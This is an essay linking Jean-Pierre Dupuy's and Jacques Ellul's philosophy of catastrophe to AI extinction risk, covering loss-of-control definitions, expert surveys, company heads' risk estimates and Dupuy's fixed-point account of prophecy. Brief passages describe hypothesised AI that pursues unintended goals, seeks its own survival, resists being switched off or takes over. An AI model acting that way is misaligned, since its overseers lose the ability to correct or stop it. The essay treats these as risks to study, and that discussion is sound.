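# French philosophy of catastrophe and the risk from artificial intelligence

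## Dupuy, Ellul and the question of AI catastrophe

The French philosophy of catastrophe is a loose body of writing, most of it from the 1950s onward, about disasters that people bring on themselves through their own technology. The two most important figures here are Jean-Pierre Dupuy, an engineer turned philosopher, and Jacques Ellul, a law professor who became a sociologist of technology. Dupuy holds that people will act against a coming catastrophe only if they think of it as part of a fixed future. Ellul held that modern societies serve their methods and machines at least as much as they use them. Both developed these ideas with nuclear weapons, the environment and the growth of the state in mind, rather than artificial intelligence (AI). But since 2023 many of the people who build AI have warned that it could cause human extinction, and Dupuy has spent twenty-five years thinking about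 warnings of this kind.

### Jean-Pierre Dupuy

Dupuy (1941–) studied at the schools that train France's senior state engineers, entering the École polytechnique in 1960 and the École des Mines de Paris in 1964. He gained admission to the Corps des Mines, a small corps of engineers whose members hold many of the top posts in French administration and industry. On his Stanford University page, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he calls himself a philosopher with a background in mathematics and logic. He has taught there for one quarter of each year for nearly four decades.

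His base in France was the CREA, a research centre for philosophy and cognitive science that he founded at the École polytechnique in 1982 with the writer Jean-Marie Domenach. Dupuy recalled in *Je n’ai eu qu’un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m’ennuyer* (2013) that the school would accept a philosophy centre only if it kept something of the mathematical spirit, which to him meant building models. One of its early public seminars used formal models to compare Hobbes, Rousseau, Marx and Keynes. He kept this approach in his work on catastrophe, which draws on game theory and the logic of time as much as on moral philosophy. He also wrote a history of cybernetics, the attempt by John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and others in the 1940s to build a science of mind from concepts such as information and feedback. Dupuy regards cybernetics as the parent of both cognitive science and AI,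 so he knew AI's origins long before it became a public worry.

Dupuy served on several French state bodies, but he does not seem to have felt at home in France. According to the biographical note in his *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (2003), he sat on the Conseil général des Mines, the senior council of his corps, and on the ethics committee of the national institute for agricultural research. He later became the first chair of the ethics committee at the French nuclear safety authority, according to his interviewers in *Time and catastrophe*. He wrote in *Et l’Ouphipo fut* that he practises philosophy abroad because France despises people who leave the marked path.

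The book that made Dupuy's name in this field, *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("for an enlightened doomsaying"), came out in 2002 and was only partly a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, Childs's review of the English translation, places the writing in the aftermath of the attacks. But according to a note in the book's 2004 paperback, Dupuy presented a first version on 1 March 2001, six months before them, at the opening session of a seminar on risk that the state planning commission ran with the environment and finance ministries. The attacks more directly prompted his second book of 2002, *Avions-nous oublié le mal ?* ("had we forgotten evil?"), on political thought after 11 September.

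Dupuy's older sources were the atomic bomb and ecology. In an essay on the survival of humankind, he writes that the bomb made our species potentially the maker of its own end. Ecology came to him largely through the social critic Ivan Illich. In a review of the 2002 book for the futures-studies journal *Futuribles*, Delannoy traces the book's starting idea, that the industrial model of development carries the seeds of its own destruction, to Illich. By 2003 Dupuy was giving three reasons why the Western way of life could hardly last another half-century: cheap fossil fuel would run out, much of what remained lay in the most unstable regions of the world, and the climate was warming faster than governments would admit. He added that nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter atom by atom, might offer a rescue but would bring dangers of its own.

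AI was marginal to this picture. In the essay on survival, Dupuy cites the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. But the list of looming disasters on Dupuy's Stanford page, which includes nuclear war, climate, finance, synthetic biology and genome editing, does not mention AI.

In the 2003 text, Dupuy wrote that the experts know what is coming and that in France the state's technical corps have passed this knowledge on to one government after another, "en vain". He blamed politicians who know little science and see no further than the next election or the national border. He belonged to one of those corps himself, so he wrote with inside knowledge but also with a grievance.

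### Jacques Ellul

Ellul (1912–1994) never had that sort of access and probably would not have wanted it. He came from a poor and very mixed family in Bordeaux, wrote his doctorate on an institution of Roman law, and was teaching law when the Vichy government dismissed him in 1940 because his father counted as a foreigner. He spent the war in a village between the Garonne and the Dordogne, growing potatoes and working for the Resistance, then returned to Bordeaux and stayed. In *Biography of Jacques Ellul (1912–94)*, Chastenet counts almost a thousand articles and about fifty books by him, on law, propaganda, revolution and the Bible. He was a Protestant who held national office in the Reformed Church of France until 1970, an anarchist sympathizer, and an early ecologist who campaigned to protect the Aquitaine coast.

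Three of Ellul's books form a trilogy on what he called technique, meaning all the methods, not only machines, that people choose for their efficiency in every field. *La Technique ou l'Enjeu du siècle* (1954) is about how technique changes society. *Le Système technicien* (1977) treats technique as a system in itself. *Le bluff technologique* (1988) criticizes the way people talk about technology, including computing and telecommunications. The first volume was the most successful abroad. The novelist Aldous Huxley discovered and promoted it, and ten years after its French publication Ellul was famous in American universities. Hundreds of Californian students came to Bordeaux to study under him.

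Ellul was received less warmly in France. Patrick Chastenet told Ranc (2020) in an interview that critics in the 1950s often dismissed Ellul as a café-bar Cassandra for asking whether technical progress was always human progress. Chastenet, who heads the French Ellul association and is not a neutral source, attributes the neglect partly to an intellectual life centred on Paris and partly to Ellul's open Christianity.

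According to Chastenet, freedom is the theme that runs through all of Ellul's work. Ellul granted that people in modern societies are richer than any serf, but he doubted that they were freer, since they mostly serve the technique they believe they are using. A society could lose much of its freedom this way without any explosion or deaths, so Ellul should not be read as a prophet of one great disaster. Dupuy, by contrast, is concerned with catastrophic events, such as a flood or a nuclear exchange, and with the point after which it is too late.

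So calling Dupuy and Ellul a tradition is somewhat loose. Scholars who describe such a tradition tend to include other people. Gillouard (2020), in *L'éthique en temps de catastrophe*, groups Dupuy with the German philosopher Hans Jonas, the French philosopher Pierre-Henri Castel and the collapsologists, a French movement that since about 2015 has predicted the collapse of industrial civilisation, but does not include Ellul. Ellul is linked to Dupuy mostly through a shared circle of foreign authors, above all Illich. Dupuy names Illich first among his masters, and Illich gave an address in Ellul's honour at Bordeaux in November 1993, according to Monoskop's *Jacques Ellul*.

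Three of these foreigners recur throughout the French literature. Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* that technology has become so powerful that people now have a duty to foresee its distant consequences, even where foresight is impossible. Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher who studied with Jonas at Marburg. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy judges him the most profound and daring thinker on the catastrophes of the twentieth century. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born theologian and philosopher, held that institutions and tools begin to defeat their own purpose once they grow past a certain size.

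### Catastrophic and existential risk from AI

In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), Grey and Segerie, researchers at the French Center for AI Safety, define a catastrophic risk as one of harm that would spread across many countries and affect about a tenth of the world's population, but from which humanity could eventually recover. The harm need not be fatal, so mass unemployment could qualify. An existential risk allows no recovery. It covers human extinction and also futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them, whether to AI systems or to a regime that nobody can remove. Grey and Segerie conclude that only prevention is useful against existential risks, because nobody gets to learn from a first failure. Dupuy says something similar when he insists that each of the great threats is a singular event, with no record of past frequencies. But Grey and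 Segerie cite the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord on this point.

They sort the causes into three kinds. People may misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. AI systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Harm may also build up as AI spreads through the economy and politics, without any single system misbehaving. Power may concentrate, people may forget how to do things for themselves, and human agency may gradually decline. This last kind sounds much like Ellul, although he did not make the comparison himself.

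Loss of control is a narrower idea, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems or the process that produces them. The process matters because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and people could lose control of it even if they could still switch off each individual system. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had contributions from more than a hundred experts and an advisory panel with members from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. It classes loss of control as a hypothesised malfunction. In the summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very costly or impossible. Published definitions differ considerably. Under most of them, a loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe, since people might regain control,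 but it is the most discussed way for one to begin.

The idea quickly became respectable. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger that AI could wipe out humanity the same sort of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories, listed in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, experts found it hard to voice their worst fears, so the organisers kept the statement short enough for many people to sign.

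By the autumn of 2026 AI catastrophe was no longer a taboo subject, and warnings about it were coming from inside AI companies and reaching heads of government. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit and wrote that people building AI privately believe it could kill everyone within a decade. According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), the post drew 156 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, confirmed its substance. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Two weeks later heads of government at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence,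 meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aguirre, in *Statement* (2026), welcomed their words on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and asked for practical measures.

### The puzzle

France seems like the country that should have been first to heed warnings of AI catastrophe. The state had trained Dupuy, a philosopher of catastrophe, and then appointed him to its own committees. Ellul had written about techniques that escape their users' control decades before AI researchers began to write about loss of control. French law included the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty must not delay measures against grave and irreversible damage. Yet on the usual account, the French presidents, commissions and parliamentary reporters who dealt with AI largely set its catastrophic risks aside. Documents from these officials and bodies could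 still show that account to be wrong.

The most obvious sign of influence is a commission citing Dupuy or Ellul, or inviting one of their students to a hearing. Citations are easy to overrate, though, because a text may quote a thinker in its preface without drawing on him in its recommendations. Reasoning distinctive to one of them is better evidence. A minister who says that AI calls for caution could have taken that from the 2023 statement, from Brussels or from common sense. But an official report that refused to put a probability on an AI disaster because it would be a singular event, or urged readers to treat the disaster as already part of the future, would be using Dupuy's reasoning whether or not it named him. An official who argued that nobody really chooses the direction of AI, because the search for efficiency determines it, would be using Ellul's. The best evidence would be a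 decision that changed after such an argument reached the people making it, but minutes detailed enough to show this rarely become public.

A lack of influence is harder to show. A report on AI in schools that never mentions extinction is no evidence either way about Dupuy's influence, since nobody would expect the subject there. The evidence would be much stronger if a commission considered existential risk by name, rejected it, and never dealt with the one French philosopher who had worked on such risks for two decades, especially if engineers from his own corps sat on the commission. The record in other fields matters too. If the tradition shaped French policy on nuclear safety or the environment but not on AI, the explanation must lie in something particular to AI. If it shaped policy nowhere, its absence from AI policy needs little separate explanation.

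French philosophy of technology can also encourage disbelief in AI catastrophe. The open letter that Elon Musk and others signed in March 2023 expressed a fear of "digital minds", which a 2025 essay in the French online review La Vie des idées calls a mythology. The essay relies on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology who was already attacking this way of imagining machines in the 1960s. An official who had read Simondon closely might dismiss the extinction warnings for that reason, and a search that counted only frightened officials would miss that official.

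## Why people disbelieve catastrophes they know are coming

The usual explanation for an ignored warning is that the evidence was not yet good enough. Dupuy thinks this is mostly an excuse. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he gave at Stanford in 2005, he argued that the real obstacle to action is disbelief. The argument has five steps:

1. The people in charge already know that a catastrophe is coming, because experts have told them.
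2. They do nothing until it arrives.
3. So ignorance is not what stops them, and more research will not get them moving.
4. What they lack is belief. They can repeat the forecast, but they do not treat the disaster as something that is going to happen.
5. They lack belief because of the way people ordinarily think about the future, in which a disaster seems possible only after it has happened.

Inaction alone doesn't show disbelief. Someone can know about a disaster, fully believe in it and still do nothing, because acting requires sacrifice, because someone else would get the benefit, or because nobody can act effectively alone. So Dupuy needs separate evidence that people disbelieve what they know.

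Dupuy writes that almost nothing about the coming disasters is uncertain, yet in the same paper he argues that nobody can predict them, even in principle. Both can be true if people know that a disaster will come but not when or how. One of his examples is a financial bubble, which an investor can be sure will burst without having any idea when.

### Bergson and the war of 1914

Dupuy's main example of this disbelief is the philosopher Henri Bergson, who learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Bergson was shocked, but he also felt a kind of admiration for how easily the war had passed from an abstract idea into reality. Until that day war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". If asked that July, he would presumably have said war was likely, but he still would not have expected it to happen.

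This is decent evidence that the state of mind exists, but it comes from one man, who didn't publish the memory until 1932. People don't remember very reliably what they thought before a famous event.

Bergson developed an explanation in his thinking about art. He thought an artist creates the possibility of a work at the same time as the work. Before *Hamlet* existed, nobody could have listed it among the plays someone might write, but afterwards everybody could see that it had been possible all along. Dupuy extends this to destruction. After 11 September 2001 people said that the worst had now become possible, and he concludes that the terrorists created the possibility along with the attack.

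Dupuy admits the common-sense objection that the attacks must have been possible before they happened. The word "possible" has two meanings here. An event can be possible because nothing prevents it, or because people count it among the things that might happen to them. The attacks were possible beforehand in the first sense but, for most people, not in the second. Dupuy needs only this distinction to explain disbelief. His stronger claim, that a catastrophe really is impossible until it occurs, depends on the theory of time he built to deal with the problem.

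Disbelief can also persist after people prevent a catastrophe, because an event that never happened still seems impossible and the effort to prevent it looks wasted. Engineers spent years repairing software to avoid the year-2000 computer bug, for example, and when little broke, many people decided that there had never been a danger. This gives even politicians who are sure a disaster is coming a reason not to act, since they may expect no thanks from voters for preventing it.

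Dupuy later described a kind of disbelief that involves no mistake. In *Penser les événements extrêmes* (2010), he borrows a parable from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor sets out in permanent fog on water that could be a pond, a lake or an ocean, and he cannot see the far shore until he is within a day of it. Very large bodies of water are much more common than a bell curve would predict. So the longer he sails without seeing land, the larger the water probably is, and the further away he should expect the shore to be. He therefore expects the longest remaining voyage just before the shore comes into view.

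Dupuy thinks speculators before the 2008 crash were in this position. They grew more optimistic with every month the bubble lasted, and with good reason, but they could still have known that its end would surprise them. He concludes that people should be most on their guard when they have the best grounds for optimism. He does not apply this to AI. A company that has released one model after another without disaster would be in the sailor's position only if AI accidents follow the same sort of distribution, and nobody has the data to tell whether they do.

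### The inverse principle of risk evaluation

Dupuy's other explanation is more psychological. He cites an English researcher, whom he leaves unnamed, for an "inverse principle of risk evaluation", by which a community seems to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. According to this principle, people who see no remedy, or none they could live with, don't see the danger either. Dupuy adds that taking these threats seriously would mean questioning what people have learned to call progress, with consequences so large that they prefer not to believe in the threats.

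Unlike the claims about time, this one can be tested. If it is right, recognition of a risk should jump when a cheap solution appears, even if the evidence for the risk has not changed. Dupuy says the researcher had numerous examples, but he gives none of them.

Among people who argue about AI in public, the pattern seems to run the other way, with those who see solutions more likely to play down the risk. In their work on podcast interviews, Koçak, Puranam and Truong compare two well-known guests. Yann LeCun, one of the scientists behind modern AI, thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep the dangers manageable, so he calls them overstated. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks that controlling a superintelligence permanently is about as feasible as a perpetual motion machine, and he is among the most alarmed people in the field. The principle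 is about communities with a way of life to protect, not individual experts, so this comparison does not refute it, but it is a reason not to assume that the principle holds for AI.

### Anders on making and imagining

Günther Anders, the writer on twentieth-century catastrophes whom Dupuy most admires, attributed this disbelief to the limits of imagination. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("the obsolescence of man", 1956), he argued that people's ability to make things has outgrown their ability to picture what those things do, and that their ability to feel anything about the effects lags further still. He wrote that people can kill thousands, but can picture perhaps ten dead and mourn at most one.

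Günther Anders called people's failure to fear a catastrophe they know about "blindness to the apocalypse". Anyone in 1956 could find out what a hydrogen bomb does, but the facts were too large to frighten people. Anders thought modern life made the blindness worse. People who believe in progress expect history to keep improving and cannot conceive of its end. People who work in large organisations each do a small part of a job and seldom feel responsible for the whole.

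Dupuy takes two ideas from Anders. The first is the gap. In the 2010 essay, Dupuy writes that lack of knowledge is not new, but our inability to think through and imagine the consequences of our own actions is. He credits this insight to both Anders and Hans Jonas. The second is that the bomb began an "ère du sursis", an age of reprieve, in which humanity goes on living only because the end has not come yet.

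To overcome this disbelief, Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations until they could feel what they were able to do. Dupuy holds that the main obstacle is conceptual, so he wants to change how people think about the future.

Anders's account seems to fit AI only in part. Engineers are building systems whose effects they cannot picture. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. But by 1956 everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and people failed only to take it in, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligent AI do anything. Someone who cannot picture an AI catastrophe may have a weak imagination or may not know what would happen, and Anders's idea covers only the first case.

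### Company heads who warn and keep building

The best evidence for Dupuy's view in AI comes from the people who run the companies. Elon Musk of xAI has put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10–25%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that Musk, Amodei and Altman have all given figures of roughly this size and have kept developing AI. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, in a post that Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. If an engineer gave a bridge a one-in-ten chance of collapsing and kept building it, most people would assume he did not really believe his own number.

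But someone who gives a catastrophe a 10–25% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so he doesn't know that it is coming. And Amodei's figure is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025), not for extinction.

It is also unclear how much knowledge such a number contains. Growiec and Prettner break the probability of doom into four parts: the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that, if its goals were right at first, nobody can correct them later (p₄). Then

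p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone who knows nothing about this and sets every probability to one half gets 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, thinks a takeover fairly unlikely (p₂ = 0.3) and sets p₃ at 0.3 and p₄ at 0.5 gets about 20%. So a figure of about 20% can come from either careful reasoning or complete ignorance. Geoffrey Hinton, who recently said 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is making a wild guess. Shendruk makes the same complaint about Hubinger's figure, which has no data behind it.

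Even if the company heads mean their numbers, they may fully believe in the danger and still have reasons to keep building AI. Amodei gave his in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that if Anthropic did not build AI, people would either lose these benefits or see authoritarian governments get the technology first.

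Competition alone may keep people in the AI race, even if they all believe it could lead to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner compare the race to a situation in game theory where each player's best move is to continue as long as the others do, even though all of them would be better off if everyone stopped.

Critics on the left suspect that the warnings are insincere, or at least convenient. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

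One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at how company heads respond when a joint slowdown is on offer. Those who keep going only because of competition should welcome it, while those who don't believe their own warnings have little reason to give up money to avoid something they don't expect. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman agreed that companies should "pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

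This is evidence for competition over disbelief, but it is weak because calling for a slowdown is easy and outside evaluators cost much less than a delayed model. If rivals and governments offered a binding agreement and the companies then found reasons not to sign it, Dupuy's explanation would be much more plausible.

### How far the experts disagree

Dupuy's argument assumes that experts know the catastrophe is coming. That was a fair description of climate change, which he mainly had in mind, but it is not a fair description of AI. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey in 2023, with 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was 16.2% because a minority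 gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) records that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as serious as extinction. These answers are three years old, and the field has changed a good deal since.

Answers depend heavily on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. Growiec and Prettner list estimates by prominent individuals that range from under 0.01% (LeCun) to over 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). They took these from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development.

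Experts agree more about smaller catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts using the Delphi method, in several rounds with the group's results shown in between. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and some hurricanes have cost more than that.

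For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and got 111 answers. Two-thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from safety researchers. He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and others expect advanced AI to be an agent that resists control. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible.

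Many respondents did not know the arguments. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would also seek things like resources and its own survival. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% thought that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and some of the correlations are weak (−0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated). The response rate was about 10%, so the percentages may be quite inaccurate.

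Two of Field's results could support Dupuy. Field gave each respondent a short text to read, in some cases the Bill Joy essay that Dupuy cites, and opinions hardly changed. If people disbelieved only because they lacked information, the texts might have had more effect, although five minutes of reading is a weak test. Respondents who wanted AI that outperforms the best human scientists soon also agreed much more strongly that AI could be switched off than those who never wanted it (3.4 against 1.8 on a five-point scale). Dupuy could say that people who are attached to progress find the danger incredible. But people who think AI is easy to switch off also have more reason to want it soon, so ordinary disagreement would explain the result equally well.

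In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists pair by pair. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, half of what one would expect from how often the speakers appealed to facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

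This is the strongest evidence against applying Dupuy's argument to AI. People who argue about causes and forecasts in this way have no shared knowledge that some of them refuse to believe. However, Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people state, which may not be the reasons they hold. A speaker who finds extinction unbelievable could easily produce a causal argument to justify the feeling.

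### Who disbelieves and who merely doubts

Ordinary doubt is enough to explain why LeCun and others who put the risk near zero do not act. They have considered the arguments and rejected them. Experts' views also respond to events, as one would expect if they held ordinary doubts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Such large swings also show that no one should rely much on these opinions. Respondents who have never encountered the arguments don't know about the risk, so they have nothing to disbelieve.

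Doubt is a much poorer excuse for inaction for someone who accepts the median figure of 5%. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would pay a large sum to remove even a small risk. If she could not reduce the risk to zero, she might prefer not to build such AI. The gains from AI could outweigh the risk of extinction only if there is no upper limit to how much extra wealth can benefit people, and even then she would pay a lot for safety. So it does not much matter whether the right figure is 5% or 20%, and Dupuy has a point here when he calls uncertainty an alibi. Governments can do a good deal about the risk, though a single researcher who gives 5% can do little.

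Disbelief would be easiest to show in governments. A company head can say that a rival would take over the work if he stopped. A government can bind every company on its territory at once, though it still has to worry about other countries. The clearest case would be a minister who accepted a substantial probability of disaster, had measures available with acceptable drawbacks, knew that other countries were ready to take them too, and still did nothing. If the minister had listened to LeCun and concluded that the danger was negligible, that would be doubt rather than disbelief, and better evidence might change his mind.

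## The paradox of prophecy and Dupuy's answer

If someone predicts a disaster in order to prevent it, and people believe the prediction and act in time, the disaster doesn't happen and the prediction turns out to be false. Hans Jonas, who described this paradox in 1979, thought that prophets of doom should accept it. Dupuy thought it needed solving, and his solution is the core of enlightened doomsaying.

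### Jonas and the duty to foresee

Dupuy explains that the duty to foresee proposed by Jonas starts from a contradiction. Technology sets off processes so powerful and complex that people have to foresee where they lead, but that same power and complexity makes it impossible to do so. Normally, people have no duty to do what nobody can do. Dupuy agrees with Jonas that the way out lies in metaphysics, the theory of what is real, and in particular in how people think about the future.

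Jonas's practical advice was simpler. When forecasts conflict, he gave the bad one priority. Gillouard explains that, under this rule, people deciding whether to use a technology that might end humanity should treat that outcome as certain, even if they have reason to doubt it. The rule applies only to the decision, and Jonas did not think the catastrophe was certain. He also warned against calling anything inevitable before people had seriously tried to avoid it.

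Jonas also didn't expect fear to arise by itself. Future generations don't exist yet, so nobody can see them suffer, and he thought people would have to make themselves afraid on purpose. They could then feel something stronger, a kind of remorse in advance for what they were about to do. Gillouard objects that this works only on people who already accept that they owe something to the future. A minister who doesn't care about the year 2100, for example, has no reason to try it.

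Jonas wrote that the purpose of predicting doom is to prevent it, and that it would be very unjust to mock the people who raised the alarm because the worst never came, since their mistake might be their merit. Childs lists a chapter in Dupuy's 2002 book whose title includes the words "Jonah vs. Jonas". In the Bible, God sends Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall. They repent and God spares the city. Jonah is furious because he now looks like a false prophet, whereas a prophet who shared Jonas's view would have been delighted.

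### Traffic warnings and prophecies

Many warnings do not face this paradox. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), Dupuy gives the example of Bison futé, the French traffic service that tells drivers which days and routes to avoid. It forecasts what the roads would be like if drivers kept to their plans. If enough of them leave a day earlier and the jam never forms, nobody says the service was wrong, because its forecast was conditional on those plans.

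A prophet says unconditionally what will happen. If the prophecy leads people to prevent the event, the prophet was wrong. Dupuy keeps the prophecy unconditional because he thinks people don't believe in disasters that are only possible. He therefore needs a forecast that describes the real future and still helps people avoid the catastrophe in it.

The difference is less clear in practice than in his definitions. In his 2005 Stanford paper, a footnote gives traffic warnings as an example of the conditional kind, but the main text lists the next day's traffic among the things forecasters announce as though they were "written in the stars". Both descriptions can be right, because a forecaster might publish what would happen if nobody reacted, or might first estimate how many drivers will change their plans and publish what will happen after that. The two forecasts may have the same wording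 but quite different numbers.

### Two kinds of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary view of time "occurring time". In this view, the future is a decision tree, and people's choices settle which branch becomes real. Prevention makes sense only if there are other branches to avoid. If a town builds a dyke and the river never floods it, the dyke was still worth the money because the flood could have happened.

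His alternative is "projected time", a loop in which past and future determine each other. People act on the future they expect, and their actions produce that future. The future is fixed, and anything that never happens was impossible all along, so the people in the town can't say that they prevented a flood that never came. Dupuy accepts this, and writes that in projected time prudence can never take the form of prevention.

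Dupuy thinks people can act freely in a fixed future, although this sounds like fatalism. In his example, the sentence "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" could already be true today, and John could still pay of his own free will. Most people would say that the sentence is neither true nor false yet, because John could still decide not to pay. Dupuy calls this inference a fallacy. Philosophers have defended similar positions for centuries. Projected time is unusual because the future also acts on the present, through people's expectations of it.

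Dupuy says he has tried to show that projected time is coherent. He does not try to prove that time really is a loop. He recommends thinking in projected time because people who see a disaster as part of a fixed future may finally believe in it.

### Fixed points and the French Plan

In projected time, a forecaster must find a forecast that stays true after people have heard it and reacted to it. Mathematicians call this a fixed point. Dupuy imagines a biblical prophet whose words everyone believes. The prophet claims to read the future, but he has worked out how his listeners will react, and he announces a future that their reactions will bring about. Dupuy admits this is a trick and that it works best when the listeners don't know about it.

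In a more democratic version, a group acts as its own prophet. Dupuy's best example is French economic planning after the war, as Pierre Massé ran it when he headed the planning commission in the 1960s. The planners consulted widely to find an image of the future that was, in the economist Roger Guesnerie's words, "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable and sufficiently credible" to make people bring it about.

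Suppose that steel companies will build a new mill only if car makers expand, and that car makers will expand only if there is more steel, so both wait. If a plan forecasts growth in both industries and both believe it, they both invest and the growth happens. The companies all know that the forecast depends on what they do, yet each treats it as given. The planners must forecast growth that the companies can achieve, or the forecast fails. Dupuy insists on this condition because without it any utopia would do as a plan.

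### Why the forecast needs an accident

The same method fails with a catastrophe. Suppose people agree on an image of the future bad enough to repel them and credible enough to make them act. They act, and the catastrophe doesn't happen, so it was not the future. In projected time it was not even possible. A catastrophe that people can avoid therefore can't be the fixed point. A perfectly safe future can't be one either if people are safe only because they are afraid, since in that future they would have nothing to fear.

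Dupuy's solution is to add the words "barring an accident". In the fixed future, people avoid the catastrophe, but that future still contains it as an accident. He gives the accident a very small weight, ε (epsilon). In the 2005 paper he writes that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε *because* there is a probability ε that it will not work.

Dupuy means the "because" literally. For a lock, failing 1% of the time and working 99% of the time are the same fact, and the failures don't make it work. But in Dupuy's scheme, what remains of the catastrophe frightens people into avoiding it. The deterrence works if ε is tiny but fails if ε is exactly zero, because then nothing in the future would frighten them. Dupuy thinks this sudden break at zero is a sign of something like the indeterminacy of quantum physics.

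In the 2020 article he explains the idea with a pun on the French verb *contenir*, which, like the English "contain", means both to have something inside and to hold it back. A good prophecy of happiness, he says, contains misfortune in both senses. He also uses Philip K. Dick's story "Minority Report", in which three seers predict crimes. When they disagree, two of them produce the official prediction, and the third's dissenting opinion remains attached to it. Dupuy wants a prophecy of doom to be like that, with safety as the main forecast and the disaster as the minority report.

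### An illustration with numbers

Dupuy's texts give no formula for how people react to a forecast, but an invented one shows why zero is special. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening if nobody worries about it. Forecasters publish a risk *p*, people believe it and take precautions, and the more frightening the forecast, the more they do. Suppose the risk after they have reacted is

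0.5(1 − p)²

| Published forecast | Risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 40.5% |
| 27% | 27% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

Forecasts of zero risk and of certain disaster both prove false, because in the first case nobody takes precautions and the risk is 50%, while in the second everyone does everything possible and the risk disappears. The only forecast that stays true is 2 − √3, or about 27%. Forecasters could find it by trial and error, starting at zero and replacing each forecast with the risk that results from the public's reaction to it. Their forecasts would then be 50%, 12.5%, 38%, 19%, 33% and so on, settling near 27%.

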